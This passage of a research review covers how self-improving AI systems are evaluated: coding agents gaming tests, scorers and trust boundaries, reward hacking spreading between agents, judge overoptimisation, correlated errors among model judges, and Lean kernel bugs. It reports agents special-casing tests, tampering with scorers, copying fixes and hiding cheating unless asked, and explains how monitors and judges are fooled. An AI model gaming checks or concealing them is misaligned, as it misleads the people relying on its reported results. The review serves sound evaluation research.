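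These figures count risky behaviour, not all of which is cheating. Programmers often consult a project's history, and one of the team's examples of altering tests is an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a bug. The two kinds of tampering were correlated with low pass rates, but they didn't necessarily cause them. Perhaps the team had already closed some loopholes, or agents tamper more on tasks they can't solve.

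Runs in which the agent obtained a finished solution had the highest pass rate. Hidden tests offer no protection against this, because a copied fix is usually correct and so passes tests that the agent has never seen. The tests then accurately measure the program but not the agent's ability to write it.

The team therefore added a monitor that penalised suspicious actions during training, and updated its list of warning signs as the model changed. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of solutions that passed the tests without triggering the monitor rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share that passed but triggered it fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. However, the team used the same monitor to train the model and to classify solutions as clean,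 so the improvement may include learned shortcuts that the monitor did not detect. Only an independent review could measure how many.

### The trust boundary

A scorer can keep its tests secret and still report a false pass if it relies on something the agent can influence. The trust boundary is the line between what the agent can influence and what the scorer relies on. Suppose the operators add the hidden tests after the agent has finished, but run them in the workspace it has been changing. If files the agent left there can affect how the results are recorded, the agent can turn a failure into a pass without seeing a test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks, found 219 design flaws, and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

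Moving the scoring out of reach of the submitted files can change the result even if the test cases stay the same. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small models on programming problems with a scorer whose reports the submitted files could alter. They also ran a stricter scorer, which called each program directly on the same inputs and checked the answers itself. When the models' instructions described the first scorer's weaknesses, the pass rate from that scorer rose during training, while the rate from the stricter scorer stayed near zero. Telling the models not to exploit the weaknesses slowed and reduced the tampering but did not prevent it.

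Ghosh ran each agent in a container, an isolated workspace, and the host computer copied the agent's files only after the container had stopped. The host then ran the tests on that copy in new containers. It also kept a signed log of every command, stored where the agent could not change it. Fixed rules applied to this record found 27 of the 55 cheats. They missed the others because an agent can cheat by writing a special case into its own program without tampering with anything, so an accurate record can show nothing unusual. A language-model judge that read the record found all 55. It found the same 55 from the agents' final reports alone, because every agent that had cheated admitted it when asked to write a report. Unless asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus did not mention the cheating in any of their 52 cases.

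A judge also needs a reliable record. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh rewrote a transcript stored on the agent's side of the boundary, and a simple keyword-based judge no longer detected two of the agent's actions, though the signed log still contained both. The demonstration shows a weakness in this setup, but Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs.

### How tampering spreads between agents

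Agents that work together often reuse one another's programs, and a false pass can make a bad program look worth copying. Hu and colleagues showed agents programs written for earlier tasks by two of their models that had learned to tamper in training. The agents themselves had received no such training. After seeing ten examples from the more influential of the two models, Claude Opus 4.7 tampered in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5's rate rose to about a quarter in cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again with feedback.

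Whether the behaviour dies out depends partly on how often agents succeed honestly. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it, and a small fraction x of passing programs involve tampering. The chance of seeing one is then about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent copies the tampering after seeing one example, and u its success rate when it sees none. The fraction in the next generation is approximately

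(kθ/u) · x.

With five examples and θ at 10%, the fraction shrinks by more than a third at each step if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, but grows by a quarter if they succeed 40% of the time. This fits the experiments. Honest programs generally diluted the tampering on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks it sometimes persisted or increased after the original source had left. The formula applies only while tampering is rare, and it assumes that agents see randomly chosen examples and respond to them in a fixed way.

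Separate reviewing agents blocked most of the tampered programs but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more tampered programs when they could see that the original scorer had passed them, so an unreliable result from one check can weaken the next.

The starting conditions were artificial. Hu and colleagues first trained the source models on made-up documents about the testing software, then trained them with rewards from a scorer with known weaknesses. Source models given only one of these kinds of training passed on almost no tampering. The experiment shows that tampering can spread once one agent has learned it, but it does not measure how often agents learn it in ordinary use.

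### From artificial tasks to ordinary use

Impossible tasks are good for comparing safeguards, because every pass counts as a violation and researchers can change one condition at a time. But the cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the description. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. Yet Sonnet 5.5 had cheated on 43% of Ghosh's problems with one wrong value.

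The agents may have cheated partly because their instructions conflicted. Ozer and Nti told them to follow the description, but also that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. When they added one sentence giving the description priority, seven models made a total of 280 attempts without cheating. Ghosh also found that a single added sentence could help. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 problems without one, on six when told that a person would review the work, and on one when told not to write special cases for the tests. Many of the passes on impossible tasks may therefore reflect a guess about what the user wants most. Gabor and colleagues note that correcting a wrong test can even be helpful. It is harder to excuse agents for not telling the user about the conflict. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the three models that cheated disclosed the conflict clearly in only 27% of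 attempts, although they had noted it in their reasoning in 95%.

Researchers also disagree about whether difficulty encourages cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on the altered versions of tasks that were originally easy. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which compares eight models on 20 tasks, found that more models tried to cheat on the harder tasks. These results may be compatible, because an agent can often complete most of an easy task before it reaches the impossible test, while on a hard but solvable task it may cheat because it is stuck. Automatic labels can also be wrong. In *Coding or Cheating?*, one detector flagged every model for inspecting a project's build settings when the task was to repair the build.

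Cheating rates are lower in evaluations that were not designed to provoke cheating. Gabor and colleagues cite tests of GPT-5 by the evaluation organisation METR, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts, or 2.3%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads the transcripts of its published capability evaluations by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. To its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected in the results it reports, though its reviewers could have missed some cases.

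*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined everyday programming, using 114,134 sets of changes that 391 Java projects had accepted. Of these, 18,375 showed signs of an agent's involvement. Compared with other changes of similar size in the same project, those made with agents had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests and between about a half and three-quarters of the odds of deleting them. They also modified existing tests less often. Agents that routinely removed inconvenient tests would probably leave the opposite pattern. But the data include only changes that the projects accepted, usually after developers had reviewed them, and would not reveal a special case written into the program itself to pass a test. An agent may also leave an outdated test in place because it doesn't know that the test no longer applies, so fewer deletions are not always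 a good sign.

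## Experiments with frozen, retrained and co-evolving judges

Developers often use a learned judge to grade outputs such as helpful answers or good essays, because nobody can write tests for them as programmers can for a sorting function. The judge's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes it or tampers with it, because training moves the system towards outputs that the judge never learned to grade. Researchers disagree about whether to respond by keeping the judge frozen, retraining it at intervals on fresh labels from outside, or letting it improve together with the system.

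### How an unchanged judge becomes less accurate

Suppose a judge learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The longer answer is usually the more informative one, so the judge learns to favour length. This works while the system writes answers of ordinary length, but training rewards length, and the system soon writes three pages where a paragraph would do. People no longer prefer the longer answer, but the judge still scores it higher, so its accuracy on the original pairs doesn't predict its accuracy on the new ones.

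Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people grade answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the small judges and checked the results with the gold model.

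They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score R, which starts at zero, closely followed these curves:

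R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces them. By these formulas, the gains from best-of-n sampling peak at d = α/(2β) and disappear at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, they disappear at about 2.7 times the distance at which they peak. The small judge's own score keeps rising, so it does not show this decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000.

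Larger judges and judges trained on more data withstood optimisation better, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A language model five times larger gained less from optimisation but exploited the judge no more than the smaller model did. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a judge. Their gold model also cannot reveal cases in which human labellers would prefer the worse answer.

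### Recent measurements

The same rise and fall appears in newer systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical run, the training score and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training score kept rising, to 72%, but by step 600 the gold score was below its peak. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the pattern also occurs when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of more preference data.

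A system can exploit a judge without any change to its own weights. In the prompt-improvement system that Wahi describes, the judge strongly favoured certain keywords when it assessed explanations. The optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words. The boilerplate broke no rule and added no content, but it raised the score. Similarly, Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that when a language model repeatedly revised its mathematical solutions using its own feedback, the scores it gave itself rose from round to round while its accuracy stagnated.

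### The case for keeping the judge frozen

Freezing the judge keeps the standard fixed, so a higher score cannot be due to a more lenient new judge. It also stops the judge from gradually learning from the system to accept its mistakes.

In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated driving systems with a judge that predicted a driving score between 0 and 1. After one round, a judge retrained on true scores overstated the system's gain by 0.045 relative to its performance in an unseen city. A judge retrained on its own preferences overstated the gain by 0.095 and approved one worse version in each of three runs. In a separate task, a classifier judged a simulated robot arm's attempts to place objects in a basket. Retraining the classifier on a batch that contained no failures left it unable to recognise the next version's failures.

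Freezing a judge does not remove the errors it already has. When the robot arm failed while still gripping an object at the edge of the basket, the result looked like a success. In one round with such failures, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. Across the robot-arm runs, freezing the classifier from the start would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions, and no run would have kept a different version.

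A frozen judge is safer if the system earns nothing by pleasing it. Wu and Raghunathan arranged this for mathematics in three steps:

1. They showed a language model an attempted solution together with a correct one, which made the error easier to find, and trained a second copy to give the same feedback without seeing the correct solution.
2. They froze this second copy as the verifier.
3. They trained a solver to write a solution, read the verifier's feedback and revise. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the answer key.

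The solver had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After the new training, its first attempts were right 14.7% of the time on the hardest problems, up from 10.7%, and 47.7% of the time on somewhat easier ones, up from 36.7%. The same amount of more ordinary training produced no gain. The test used unseen problems and excluded close matches to the training set, and the solver made these first attempts without a verifier.

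Most of the improvement did not depend on the frozen verifier. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the frozen verifier, and to 29.8% when the solver gave itself feedback. With self-feedback, the source of the feedback changed throughout training while the answer key stayed the same. The frozen verifier was more useful when the solver could revise its work. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3% with the verifier and 39.4% with self-feedback. Wu and Raghunathan trained the solver against the verifier only once, so the experiment can't show how soon the verifier would become outdated.

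### The case for retraining on fresh labels

Retraining attacks the cause of overoptimisation directly. If people label the system's latest outputs, the new judge learns from the kind of output it will have to grade. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new judge for each round, and suppose that α and β stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and k rounds together give

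R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. Going from one judge to two adds as much as going from four to eight, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of rounds of labelling. The formula must fail once the rounds become short enough.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining the judge over four rounds. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions, a much larger reward model labelled the answers in place of people, and a new judge was trained on the labels. With the first judge, prolonged optimisation pushed the larger model's "gold" score below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even when the language model had moved just as far from its starting point. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation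 remained under every arrangement they tried.

Two details made a large difference. Judges did best when they learned from all the labels collected so far, and it was safest to return the language model to its original state at the start of each round. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, the model did not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula adds up the distances covered in successive rounds, as if training continued in this way, so it probably overestimates how well that arrangement works.

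Some evidence also comes from physical robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system that refits its reward model to the robot's own attempts between training rounds. Success rates on two tasks rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%, 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed reward model. Periodic retraining also beat a frozen judge in another comparison, which tested fitting a peg into a hole and stacking cups. That result is weaker because it came from single runs and the two methods required different amounts of data-collection effort.

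Fresh labels help only if there are enough of them. Wahi adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software repositories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A retrained judge therefore needs its own held-out data.

### The case for letting the judge improve too

A fixed test stops guiding a self-improving agent once every candidate does about equally well on it. A judge may also miss the subtler mistakes that remain after the obvious ones are gone. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), an agent practised on a simulated shopping site with help from a critic, a model that comments on its attempts. A frozen critic sometimes looked better early in training, but an agent whose critic learned alongside it later did better.

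*J-Zero* (2026) reports that a system with a co-evolving judge improved for ten rounds, whereas earlier methods stalled within two. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a language model to grade answers while a checker audits its reasoning. With a frozen checker, progress plateaued early. A larger frozen checker did well on one difficult test, but on a set of health questions it led to a score of 79.8%, compared with 85.9% when the checker improved too.

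Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to prevent the mutual adaptation that Yang and colleagues warn about. They change the judge only at set points, and only if the new one does better on a fixed test. In a July 2026 post on the same system, Iacob and colleagues compare the method to teaching, where a teacher holds the level steady while pupils master it and then raises it. The search works as follows:

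1. During each period, or epoch, one frozen judge grades every candidate agent.
2. Meanwhile the search produces rival judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers or human labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, the judge with the best anchor score takes over. Ties leave the current judge in place.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old judge and grades old candidates again when it needs them.

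The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of the judge's accuracy, so the true accuracy is probably higher. A judge that was right in 85 of 100 cases scores about 0.78, which is higher than the score of about 0.64 for one that was right in 9 of 10. Erasing the old scores is also important, because when the researchers kept them, a new judge hardly changed the ranking of the candidates. Regrading takes a lot of computation, so the judge is changed less often as the search continues.

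In programming, the search's best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. The two searches performed about equally after equal spending, but the fixed search then stopped improving. The more successful search used a code reviewer as well as the tests, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of improving the reviewer from the benefit of having one.

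In one robot experiment, researchers changed the tasks but not the judging method. Agents designed rewards to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with a progressively larger obstacle in its path. When the researchers tested the agents' designs on jumping, all five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, as did three of the five without them. Harder tasks may therefore provide some of the benefit of a changing test without a new judge.

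### Evolving a judge without human labels

In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a judge evolve without using human labels or changing any model weights. The judge is a short program that combines scores for several criteria, most of which come from a fixed language model. The judge identifies one weakness in a draft, guides a revision and selects which version to return. The system also turns successful revisions into advice for later tasks, which it stores in the "harness" (the instructions, memory and tools around the model).

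New judges must pass a test on controlled pairs, each made up of an answer and a copy with a single fault, such as an unsupported claim or a missing part. Candidates are ranked by their worst result on any type of fault, because a high average can hide poor performance on one type. If one judge is right on 95% of omissions but 55% of unsupported claims, and another is right on 75% of both, their averages are equal but the second ranks higher. To replace the current judge, a candidate must improve on its worst result, win more new comparisons than it loses, and avoid a large drop on any type of fault.

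On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, a larger language model preferred the system's answers to unassisted ones 58.3% of the time when the system's judge evolved and 56.6% when it stayed frozen. This 1.7-point difference is small for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. Removing the revision step reduced the preference rate to 50.8%, so most of the gain came from judge-guided revision, whether or not the judge evolved.

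A new judge can also judge some cases better and others worse. *JET* (2026) reports that an evolved judge reduced the error in predicted scores by about 24% on partly completed tasks, but a judge with a fixed rubric remained more accurate on complete failures. If an agent can benefit from a complete failure that looks like a success, the lower accuracy on failures could matter more than the improvement on partly completed tasks.

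### A direct comparison in a very small world

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) compared several of these designs in a world with only 4,096 possible outputs. Every output had a known true quality, so Sarr could calculate the results exactly. The agreement column gives the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true one.

| How the judge changed | True quality at the end | Agreement with the truth |
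|---|---|---|
| After every update to the system | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Never | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Once every ten updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Once every ten updates, with some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| With continual correction from the true scores | 2.214 | 0.993 |

When the system and the judge both changed after every update, true quality rose once and then barely moved, while the judge's scores kept increasing. Freezing the judge made it more accurate but did not improve the system. Updating the judge less often helped the system much more. Some of that benefit may have come from avoiding one bad run among the five, since averaging several judges also removed that run and raised the mean to 1.747. The models and the world are tiny, so the numbers can't be applied to large systems, but the experiment shows that how often a judge changes can matter as much as whether it changes.

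### Who measured the gains

Every design keeps some part of the evaluation fixed, including those that let the judge move.

| Experiment | What stayed fixed | What measured the final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Raghunathan | Verifier and answer key | Correct answers to unseen problems |
| Wolf and colleagues | The model that supplied the labels | The same model, on unseen instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | Model weights and types of test pair | A larger language model, and objective checks on three benchmarks |
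| Iacob and colleagues, programming | Tests and anchor | Held-out tests |
| Iacob and colleagues, papers and proofs | Anchor of human decisions or grades | Panels of AI judges |

The mathematics and programming results are the easiest to trust, because a judge's approval could not raise the final score. The retraining experiment by Wolf and colleagues measures how closely judges can match the source of their labels, so it would not detect any error in that source.

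Xu and colleagues' system improved its average on benchmarks with objective checks from 36.1% to 38.5%, which supports the system as a whole. But they compared a fixed judge with an evolving one only on Arena-Hard, where another language model decided the result. In the experiments with the larger of their two systems, that model was not fully independent of the judge, because the researchers had derived some of the judge's criteria by comparing the system's answers with that model's answers. This overlap cannot explain the whole gain, because the smaller system had a different comparison model and improved by more.

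Iacob and colleagues used only AI reviewers to judge the papers their agents wrote. A panel of four reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best co-evolved writer and 21.8% from the baseline. One of the four came from the same search as that writer. Without it, the average acceptance rates are about 43.7% and 25.7%, so the advantage remains. For mathematical proofs, the best co-evolved agent scored 4.33 out of 7 and an older hand-built system scored 4.07. Without the search's own grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, and the older system earned full marks more often.

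The paper-writing experiment also shows a limit of the anchor. A reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, and the search found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. Equal rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which nobody had established. Fresh human labels on the new papers would show whether they are, but the anchor doesn't contain them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in their post that a fixed anchor restricts the evaluation to what its labels can measure.

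### Using one judge to teach and another to decide

Some of the dispute disappears if the judge that guides training does not also decide which version is kept. In the driving and robot experiments, Huang and colleagues let the training judge change but used a separate, sealed evaluation to decide whether to accept each new version. This evaluation applied fixed scoring rules to conditions hidden from the system. As in Lu's paired evaluation, a new version had to show a statistically clear gain over the old one on the same cases.

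In 15 rounds that began from an existing driving model, the new versions improved on the loop's own scenes but did worse in an unseen city. Even a perfectly accurate training judge, scoring only the loop's own scenes, would have approved 8 of the 15. Freezing or retraining the judge does not correct this error, because the scores are already right for the scenes they cover.

In a set of driving comparisons with known results, the sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. In a loop designed to produce real improvements, the driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 under the sealed test and to 0.649 under the learned judge. Judging by true scores on the familiar scenes raised it further in this case, to 0.689, because the gains carried over to the new city. The sealed test left many of the smaller later changes undecided, so it protected against losses but missed some progress.

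Huang and colleagues also tested one published improvement outside the simulator. They ran two versions of a driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning, in a full-size electric van without telling the safety driver which version was driving. The newer version went further into a left-hand curve in all six pairs of drives, by 10.4 metres on average, but the safety driver had to stop both versions before the end of the curve every time. The sealed test remained undecided because six pairs were too few to establish the size of the gain.

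## Shared errors between models, and proof checkers as a different kind of check

Developers who distrust a single judge can add a second one, built by somebody else, and accept an output only if both approve it. How much this helps depends on how often the two judges make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams each write their own version.

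### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer counts as correct. Some engineers also proposed testing programs without an answer key, by running two versions on many cases and treating every output on which they agree as correct. Both ideas assume that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

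Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

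Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight of them failed together. If the programs failed independently, the chance of this happening at least once in the million cases would be less than one in ten billion, even at the highest failure rates these figures allow.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately make mistakes in the same difficult places, such as boundary cases, and the students did name similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Uneven difficulty is enough to make programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two given programs would fail together on one input in a million,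 but here they fail together on one in 10,000.

Some advocates of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers say it tested only whether the versions' failures were statistically independent. It shows that multiplying their failure rates together gives too optimistic an estimate, not that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that testing cannot establish independence for extremely reliable programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in ten billion runs, and confirming that would take tens of billions of runs.

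The question matters again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that this has led people to experiment with generating many programs from one specification.

### Two checks that each miss one error in ten

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of a system's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time. In general, if the miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the share of errors that both miss is

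p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of similarity. With both miss rates at 10%, it gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
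| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. By a standard formula, averaging the scores of n judges with pairwise correlation ρ reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.3. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement by Kohli in which nine leading language models provided about as much independent information as two independent votes.

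Asking one judge the same question repeatedly may add even less. Lu proves that if a check is wrong at most a third of the time on every case, the majority vote of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 83 runs bring the error below 1%. The proof requires errors to be independent from run to run, but a language model's learned mistakes are not independent.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

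Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But pairs of models from the same company agreed more than other pairs, so this does not fully explain the agreement. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

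More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

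Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version of κ also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and average similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

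Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. In a November 2026 experiment, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. They read most of the verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

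Using probes instead of the models' written answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. All of that gain came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. When choosing a second judge, a low error rate therefore matters more than a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, which is the more common use.

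Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues show each model a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and without an answer key they look the same as two models that are right.

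### How similarity distorts a judge's scores

Suppose a judge grades each answer by comparing it with its own. The judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it grades is right on 60. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match on a third of those 15, the judge accepts 55 + 5 answers and reports the true score of 60. If they match on 60%, it accepts 55 + 9 and reports 64. The same judge would underrate a better model. If that model is right on 90 questions, including 76 that the judge also gets right, the judge reports only about 80 because it marks the other 14 correct answers as wrong.

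Kim and colleagues found that their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Training against such a judge could widen the gap between its ratings and actual accuracy through overoptimisation.

Removing a judge's own family from a ranking would not solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues say that proving that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model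 less similar without making it less capable.

### Why shared training data would reduce independence

A model's errors can come from its own training or from mistakes in material that other models also learned from. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases. Both learned the same mistake from common sources on 2% of cases, and each model's remaining errors, on 8% of cases, occur independently of the other's. Both are then wrong on about 2.7% of cases, so each catches 73% of the other's errors. If better training reduces the independent errors from 8% to 1% but leaves the shared errors unchanged, each model is wrong on only 3% of cases. But both are wrong on 2.0%, so each catches just 33% of the other's errors.

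This would explain why correlation rises with accuracy. Fewer errors get past both models than before, but the second model has become a much poorer check on the first, and their agreement gives little information about the errors that remain.

If models train on more of the same data, more of the errors now particular to one model can become shared. Developers already use much of the same public text, some of which language models now write. Models also grade other models' training examples and choose which text to keep, so one judge's mistake can enter both a new system and the judge that later evaluates it. This explanation remains a hypothesis because neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues varied the amount of shared data. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models with additional training to follow instructions, so that training may contribute too.

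### A checker that has no training data

A proof checker avoids this source of error. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program with fixed rules, accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before. Someone who has learned a misprinted formula may persuade a colleague who used the same textbook, but the kernel won't accept the formula because it has no valid proof.

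The kernel should never accept an invalid proof, but it rejects every true claim submitted without a complete proof. A rejection is therefore not evidence that the claim is false.

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written in a different language. Nanoda performed the check that the kernel lacked, but an unrelated bug made it accept the faulty expression. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had modelled that part on the kernel.

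Knight and Leveson measured how often programs fail together on random inputs. A prover that searches for weaknesses is more dangerous than random inputs, because it can look for the rare input that defeats both checkers. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless somebody asked it to.

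*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, used the incident to question the value of separate checkers, since its author knew of no case of one catching an error that the kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught every one. So separate checkers do catch kernel errors, although these turned up in a deliberate search, not in a proof that someone had put forward as genuine.

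Lean's developers responded by adding a checker called con-leche, which has its own correctness proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this correctness proof shows that the proofs con-leche accepts are consistent, provided that set theory is. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method.

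### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

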